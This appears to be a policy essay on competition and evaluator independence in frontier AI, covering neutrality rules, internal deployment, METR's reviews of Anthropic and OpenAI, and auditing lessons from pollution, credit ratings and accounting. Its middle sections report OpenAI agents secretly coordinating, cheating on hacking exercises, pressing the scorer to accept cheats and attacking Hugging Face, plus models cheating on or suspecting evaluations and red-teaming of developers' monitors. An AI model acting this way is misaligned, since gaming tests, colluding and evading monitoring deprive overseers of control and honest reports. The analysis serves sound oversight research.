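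A developer could refuse customers controlled by a foreign adversary, listed under American sanctions or export controls, or identified by the government as security risks. The draft also has a badly worded exception for fraud, malicious activity and security incidents. It says that nothing in the law requires a developer to protect against these, but presumably should say that nothing prevents a developer from doing so.

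Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass the neutrality rule. They think the FTC could try to write one under its existing powers, but would surely be sued. Courts could impose neutrality after an antitrust case, but only on one developer at a time. Developers could also adopt it voluntarily, but Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that would work. Their draft leaves Congress to choose an enforcer, such as the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission, and to decide whether states and injured companies could sue. It sets no penalties, so nobody can yet judge whether it would deter a developer that stood to gain a lot from breaking it. A customer that suspected its requests were slower than Claude Code's would also need Anthropic's server records to prove it.

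### Neutrality compared with a ban

The AI Now Institute's list of structural remedies includes the stricter alternative, a bar on model companies entering other AI-related markets. The institute doesn't say which markets. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft defines an AI application as any software or device that relies even partly on a foundation model. Under that definition, a ban would force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT, Anthropic to give up Claude Code, and Google to give up either Gemini or its search engine.

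The table applies both remedies to the four main disputes.

| Dispute | Would the neutrality rule have prevented it? | Would a ban on applications have removed the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Probably, unless a sale to a competing developer was a good reason | No, because OpenAI would still compete in models |
| Anthropic and xAI's staff, 2026 | Unclear, because xAI may not be "similarly situated" to other customers | No, for the same reason |
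| Claude subscriptions and outside tools, 2026 | Possibly, if the price difference was unreasonable | Yes, because Anthropic would have no product to favour |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Unclear, because earlier breaches of contract may be a good reason | Only partly, because OpenAI would still fear distillation |

Ramzanali and Rajan say flatly that their rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have replied that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as Cursor. The draft covers customers tied to the developer at length but omits customers tied to a competing developer, who were the issue in three of the four disputes. Congress could fix this by stating when a competitor's ownership justifies a refusal and how much notice the customer must get.

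A ban would be a poor answer to those three disputes. It would also remove some of the strongest competitors from the market for applications, as AT&T's line-of-business bans did in telecoms, and could add a second mark-up to the price. Officials would have to decide whether an API that can search the web or run code is still only a model. The ban would work best against a margin squeeze, but a regulator could first require developers to publish separate accounts for their applications, with the model charged at API prices. On current evidence, a narrower version of the neutrality rule is the better choice for competition.

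### Would a separate deployer be more careful?

An application company that doesn't depend on one developer could refuse a model it thought unsafe. Windsurf offered more than 20 models, so it could have dropped one and stayed in business. A product team inside a developer would find it much harder to refuse, because the same executives decide whether to release the model and whether to build products on it.

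But an application company that refuses a popular model loses customers. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors when it lost direct access to Claude, and they would probably have left just as quickly if Windsurf had dropped Claude for safety reasons.

Separation might also relieve the pressure to release models quickly, since a developer without a chatbot or coding assistant would not have to match rivals' product launches. But it would still have a strong reason to release its next model early, because it would be competing for API customers, who switch readily. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that OpenAI's share of API spending fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025.

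However, developers learn from running their own products. They can see how a user reached a harmful result, whether a safeguard failed and what the user did next. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic blocked OpenCode and similar tools mainly because it could not properly diagnose the bugs they caused, which users often blamed on the model. The argument was convenient for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but the difficulty is real. A developer that sells only API access still sees the requests its model receives, unless a contract prevents it, but knows less about the person who sent them. If Congress barred developers from selling applications, it would need to require application companies to report serious misuse and failures to the developers.

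Responsibility is also harder to assign between two companies, as the railways found. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a customer's database. The developer may blame the instructions and permissions that the application company gave the model, while the application company blames the model, and each has only part of the record of what happened. A law could make the company that sold the product liable to the customer and let it recover damages from the developer if the model was at fault. This would also give application companies a reason to test models before using them.

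A neutrality rule carries a different risk, which is that developers could be sued for releasing a model cautiously. The draft forbids unreasonable discrimination in access to new versions. If a developer gave a powerful new model to a few vetted organisations first, an excluded company could sue, and the developer would have to persuade a court that its caution was reasonable. An explicit safety exception would solve this, but developers could abuse it to shut out competitors. One check would be whether the developer applies the same restriction to its own products. If it withholds a model from an outside coding assistant as too dangerous but sells the same capabilities in its own assistant, it should have to show what makes its own product safer.

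### Internal deployment

All these rules apply only when a developer sells something, so they don't cover internal deployment. A developer's engineers can still use an unreleased model to run experiments and help build the next one.

The strongest models are often unavailable to customers, because a developer has each new model before releasing it and decides how long to wait. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its accountability for how customers would use Astra while still describing the model as upcoming.

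The neutrality rule would be hard to extend to this period. It covers access to new versions but protects only customers, and a developer's engineers aren't customers. If a court counted them as customers, the developer would have to offer each new model to outside companies or keep it from its own staff. It might then sell models before it had finished testing them, or be unable to test them properly.

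A ban on applications could lead developers to use their models more internally. A developer that can't sell a coding assistant can still use its best model to speed up its own research, and it doesn't have to share the benefit. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that one developer might gain a lasting monopoly if models become better than people at improving themselves. That advantage would come largely from internal use, which their proposal doesn't regulate. A law regulating internal use would have to apply before any sale, for example by making developers report how they use unreleased models or let outsiders test a model before staff rely on it.

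## Who evaluates frontier models now, and what ties them to the developers?

Developers usually write their own safety report for each new model. Increasingly, they also let outsiders test the model or review the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

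METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Apollo Research, a London company, checks whether models deceive people, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government evaluator within the science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one within the US Commerce Department.

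| Evaluator | Owner | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own team | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything, from the start of training |
| METR | None, as a nonprofit | Donors; developers supply free use of their models | Differs by agreement, from one document to almost the access of an employee |
| Apollo Research | Separate from the developers | OpenAI offers fees or credits to all its outside testers | Unreleased OpenAI models and records of their reasoning |
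| AISI and CAISI | The British and US governments | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements |

The outside evaluators also have ties to each other. AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office.

### Ownership

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the clearest case of a developer buying a testing company. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside businesses. The tools would also produce records there for customers' compliance work, so a bank could show its regulator tests of OpenAI's agents that were run with OpenAI's own software.

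The risk of false assurance is limited because customers run Promptfoo's tests themselves and OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, which anyone can inspect. Governments and journalists also did not rely on Promptfoo for verdicts on new frontier models.

No frontier developer owns METR, Apollo, AISI or CAISI. A ban on common ownership would therefore change little for the leading outside evaluators, although it would stop a developer from buying one later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition is easy to meet, but dependence is harder to avoid because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and often needs the developer's computing power too.

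### Money and free credits

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It has enough other funding to afford this policy. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

But METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. The scale became somewhat clearer in March 2026, when attackers stole one of METR's access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR (2026) explained that it was accustomed to heavy usage and that, because it wasn't paying, its spending had no natural limit.

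The number of free tokens a developer gives an evaluator can affect what the evaluator finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with too few tokens might therefore conclude that a model is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A developer that controls the supply could cause this error without asking for any changes to the report.

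Some evaluators also take fees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers payment or credits to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire next time.

A developer's payment does more damage when readers don't know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded the work, but its contract prevented Epoch from saying so until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the problems. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch would check results with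 problems OpenAI had not seen.

None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems. But until December, outsiders had no reason to ask who had paid for the test or who could see the answers. Separate ownership would not have helped, because OpenAI didn't own Epoch, but a rule requiring Epoch to disclose its funder on the first day would have helped.

Evaluators can also have other business with a developer. Anthropic's October 2026 list of evaluators includes Accenture, a consulting firm that has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture can therefore benefit when Claude sells well, even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

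### Staff moves and family ties

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a developer or know people who do. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. She also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's agents was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano had founded the research centre where METR began.

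METR pointed to its funding rule and replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The tie would still matter in any later inquiry, where METR would have to assign someone else or tell readers about it. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose those that remain.

METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, which would normally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

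AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that former employees make good evaluators because they know how models work. That is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but a weaker one of letting them assess the team they have just left. METR now has enough staff and money to avoid such assignments in many cases. None of these facts shows that anyone softened a finding.

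### Access and control over publication

An outside evaluator usually has to accept the developer's terms before it sees an unreleased model. OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements and must submit their work for review and approval before they publish it. OpenAI says it reviews the work to protect confidential information and check facts.

OpenAI's published sample contract counts anything an unreleased model produces as confidential information, even in the assessor's own experiments. An assessor that finds a serious fault before release therefore needs OpenAI's written permission to describe it. Several assessors, including METR and Apollo, have published reports under these terms, so OpenAI does grant permission. Outsiders can't tell how often it has refused, or how often an assessor left something out because it expected a refusal.

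### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a method for cheating on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

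OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. They worked at its offices for six days instead of the two days originally planned. METR took no payment, but TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free.

The investigators needed the credits because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for three people to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of the logs. A version of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that the model reading the logs had lied to them or deliberately misled them. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was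 deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the omission was intentional.

Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

The logs were also unreliable. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, notes that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were fake. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

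OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, defining the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) lists what this and the other terms left out, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The Decoder reported that, shortly before, METR had called for investigations lasting weeks or months, with deep access.

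OpenAI interfered little with the report's text, but it had more influence over which questions the team could ask and what the team could use to answer them. According to the report's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. The findings were also embarrassing enough to suggest that the free credits hadn't made the team lenient.

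The financial tie was probably the easiest to cut. At full price, the credits would have cost less than 1% of the $71 million that METR had raised, so METR could have paid for them. But paying would not have given it a more trustworthy model to read OpenAI's confidential logs. Using another developer's model would normally mean sending the logs to a competitor. Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines at OpenAI's offices would avoid this, but such a model might miss more in the logs.

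### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review several of them. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed a later Anthropic report's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's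 methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, even though the review contained serious criticism. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Readers still couldn't check all of the criticism, because METR had seen Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

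The review was also limited because METR worked only from that document. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic has since given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the staff's risk analysis but could still redact confidential information.

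The first large result of this closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

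Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Better access strengthened METR's investigation but left outsiders less able to check its report.

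A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

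The same access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Privately, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

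Withheld evidence is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. Someone who reads an audit opinion usually can't see the company's invoices, but knows which accounting standards the auditor applied. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop standards for measuring this if it has to rely on judgements whose basis is secret.

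Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR's record suggests that this hasn't kept it quiet so far. But Anthropic's present managers chose to invite METR in, and a developer with more to hide might choose a friendlier evaluator or none at all. A legal right of access would help with that problem, but changing who owns METR would not.

### The case for keeping in-house testing

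Developers need results faster than outsiders normally deliver them. Anthropic's August report covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews this late can still correct the public record, but they can't help an engineer who needs to know whether last week's change made the model worse. Outsiders can work faster when a developer gives them an unreleased model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with METR, but they still start after the developer's own team.

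In-house teams also have knowledge and equipment that outsiders lack. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, it retrained them as a determined attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become. OpenAI said few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the experiment, so it asked outside assessors to review the method instead. They recommended improvements, and OpenAI adopted some.

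Even for a routine test, evaluators need to know how to elicit a model's best performance. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it condensed earlier work and kept the important parts. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators such advice and asks them to run at least one test with Codex, its own coding agent. The advice improves the tests, but it also gives OpenAI influence over how its own models are evaluated.

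Outside evaluators also catch problems. METR's results for GPT-5.4 initially suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when a high score might have led its developer to block its release. That result is less reassuring because the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those cases.

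Security is another reason to keep some testing inside the developers. Every organisation with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target. In May 2026 attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly hoping to reach frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data accessible to anyone who found a software bug. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never found it. METR has since hired a head of security. Some of its staff also work on Anthropic's hardware, which should leave fewer secrets on METR's systems.

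Developers' own security is far from perfect. An attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on 19 July, and that OpenAI found evidence the following day that its own agents were responsible. In-house monitoring helped identify the agents responsible quickly once somebody looked, but it had not stopped the attack.

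Outsiders can test a developer's monitoring of its AI agents without replacing the people who run it. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and another later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, whose own security teams were best placed to fix them.

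## What keeps a paid auditor honest?

Industries in which a company pays an outsider to check it, such as pollution testing, credit rating and financial auditing, are a better guide to AI evaluation than electricity grids and railways. An evaluator supplies information rather than an input that rivals need, so the danger is false assurance.

### The auditor's test

An auditor shades a report when it makes the client look better than its evidence supports. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem. Let *F* be the fees it expects from this client in future, and *p* the added chance of losing the client if it reports the problem. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches a shaded report, and *R* what the auditor would then lose in fines, other clients and perhaps its licence. The auditor gains by shading when

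*p · F > q · R*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *F* = $20 million, *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.05 and *R* = $60 million. Honesty then costs the auditor an average of *pF* = $6 million and shading costs it *qR* = $3 million, so it shades.

If an outside body assigns the auditor and the client can't dismiss it, *p* falls to 0 and honesty costs the auditor nothing. If a regulator instead repeats enough of the auditor's work to raise *q* to 0.2, shading the findings costs the auditor $12 million on average, twice as much as honesty. Raising the penalty alone would also work, but *R* would have to exceed $120 million.

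Banning auditors from owning shares in a client removes a separate temptation but changes neither side of the test, and an auditor with no shares still wants the client's fees.

*F* can also be the value of something other than money. If an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, valued future access to unreleased models at $20 million, the calculation would be the same.

### The Gujarat experiment

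The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. An auditor could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its licence. The system therefore already had separate ownership and some rotation. But a factory could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been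 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
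- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. Particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases) were above the legal limit in 59% of the colleges' readings, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

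Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the new system.

Six months after the last audits, the factories in the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the drop at 28%. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. Air pollution showed no clear change, and the fall in water pollution came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

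The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times. Factories had little reason to respond to an honest report that carried no consequences. Roughly three in ten factories in each group filed no report in a given year, a problem better auditors could not fix.

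The experiment made the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. And auditors who are paid less than the measurements cost will skip them, whoever appoints the auditors. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began.

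The test assumes that shading is calculated, but an auditor can also come to share a client's view without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial. Penalties do little to deter a bias that auditors don't know they have. Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their numbers were false, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate shading than about unconscious bias.

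Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the gains might fade if auditors and re-checkers began to collude. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who checks whom. According to J-PAL, the factories pay a fixed price for the audit. The audited company can therefore still pay, as long as it controls neither the amount nor the choice of auditor.

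### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the two main agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between these dates to study whether who pays affects the ratings.

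A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

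A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting default after they began charging issuers. It suggests that a paying client shares more private information with the agency. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned good news about the companies.

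Both effects could occur in AI. A developer that has chosen its evaluator may speak more freely to it and show it more. If a law took away that choice, it would also need to guarantee access, or the evaluator might be more independent but know less.

Charging the users of ratings creates a different bias, because some of them gain from a high rating and others from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts. The students gave higher ratings when an important client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

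Students in an experiment are a rough substitute for professional analysts, but the conflict also exists outside the laboratory. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sanctioned Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors paid. The agency had told the SEC that it didn't know its subscribers' positions, but its staff knew some of them and had told its founder, who was also its main analyst.

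### Competition and the failure of assigned ratings

In the auditor's test, competition among evaluators can make shading more attractive. A client with more alternatives can leave more easily, which raises *p*. Competition may also reduce the auditor's future profits from all its clients, which lowers *R* because the auditor has less to lose from a damaged reputation.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed as a third agency, Fitch, grew. Fitch's share of ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where its share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years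 as companies with safer "investment grade" ratings, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The harm from competition is therefore disputed, but neither study found that competition made ratings stricter.

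Ratings of mortgage securities failed on a much larger scale in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Agencies gave many of these securities their highest rating and later cut it to below investment grade. Such products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue in early 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The agencies' models also relied on data from years when house prices were rising, so even a fully independent agency could have got the ratings wrong.

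Congress responded in 2010 with a reform like Gujarat's, requiring the SEC to set up a system for assigning rating agencies to these products unless it found a better one (U.S. Code, 2010). In December 2012, the SEC's staff compared assignment with two alternatives and recommended public discussion, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC then chose not to write a rule. Its staff had warned that an issuer could accept the assigned rating and still buy a second, more flattering one. A developer could do the same with evaluations, so an assignment rule would work better if developers also had to disclose every outside evaluation they commissioned.

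### Rules for company auditors

Auditors often used to sell consulting to the listed companies they audited. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen lost its clients and effectively went out of business in 2002. The threat of losing almost everything had not kept its audit honest. The partners who handled Enron may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, or cared more about losing their biggest client than about a risk that the whole firm shared.

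The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several parts of the test. *15 USC 78j1* makes it illegal for an auditor to sell bookkeeping and certain other services to a company while auditing it, which lowers *F*. In the invented example, another $20 million of expected consulting fees would double the cost of honesty to $12 million and cancel the advantage of the re-checks. The act also created a board to inspect and discipline auditors, which raises *q* and *R*.

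The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* also requires a client's audit committee, a group of its directors, to approve the auditor's services in advance. Certain partners must leave a client's audit after five or seven years. This reduces the fees that a partner stands to lose, but not the fees that the firm stands to lose, because the firm can keep the client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, which Congress did not adopt. Companies also continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

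Britain has gone further in separating auditing from other work. In 2020 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses. Under this "operational separation", a kind of functional separation, each audit practice has its own profit and loss account. CPIA, a British audit policy group, says auditors' pay should reward quality and not sales for other parts of the firm. The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) reports that all four met the 2024 deadline and now have audit boards with independent chairs.

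The scheme remains voluntary. In 2022 the government planned to create a new regulator that could impose operational separation, with a reserve power to break the firms up. It has since dropped both the regulator and the reserve power, according to a briefing by CPIA (2026).

British audits have improved, but operational separation may not be the reason. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) dates the improvement from 2018, two years before separation began. Sarah Rapson, the FRC's head of supervision, said in 2024 that wider regulatory changes had underpinned the gains since 2020, The Accountant reported. Separation protects auditors from pressure by colleagues who want to sell consulting, but it does little about pressure from a client that might take its audit elsewhere.

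EY nearly adopted full ownership separation voluntarily. In 2022 its leaders proposed splitting the global firm into an audit company and a consulting company, largely so that the consultants could sell to EY's audit clients. They abandoned the plan in April 2023, after the leaders of the American partnership withdrew their support. A major disagreement was over how to divide the tax specialists, whom auditors need to check a client's tax bill. The split would have removed the temptation to protect consulting fees, but the audit company would still have depended on fees from the companies it audited and would have had no other business to support it.

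### Boeing's in-house certifiers

In aviation, the checker can be an employee of the company being checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. An engineer who refuses approval risks more than a single contract, because the client is also the employer.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done some of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a House of Representatives committee later criticised the conflicts of interest this created. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which almost 40% of the engineers who acted for the FAA said they had faced possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control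 over who could do this work and banned company managers from interfering with it.

Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the flight-control system. Government officials with no financial tie to Boeing also approved inadequate training for the aircraft because they didn't have the facts. The FAA had delegated work partly because Boeing's engineers knew the designs better than it did, and evaluators of frontier models likewise know less about the models than their developers do.

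### Applying the test to AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. Several of its contributors work for AI evaluation organisations, which would probably grow if governments or customers required audits. But the paper criticises how such organisations are funded.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the developer and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Banning shareholdings for the whole team might exclude too many experts, because many own shares in private developers and can't sell them quickly. Someone who recently worked for the developer could work on one narrow technical question but not lead the audit. On fees, Brundage and colleagues want more than a promise like OpenAI's that payment won't depend on the result.

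One safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for audits, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or auditors that also have other kinds of clients. A limit does more to help an auditor survive losing a client than to keep any particular report honest. A large accounting firm, for example, could easily stay below 10% and still not want to lose a $20 million contract.

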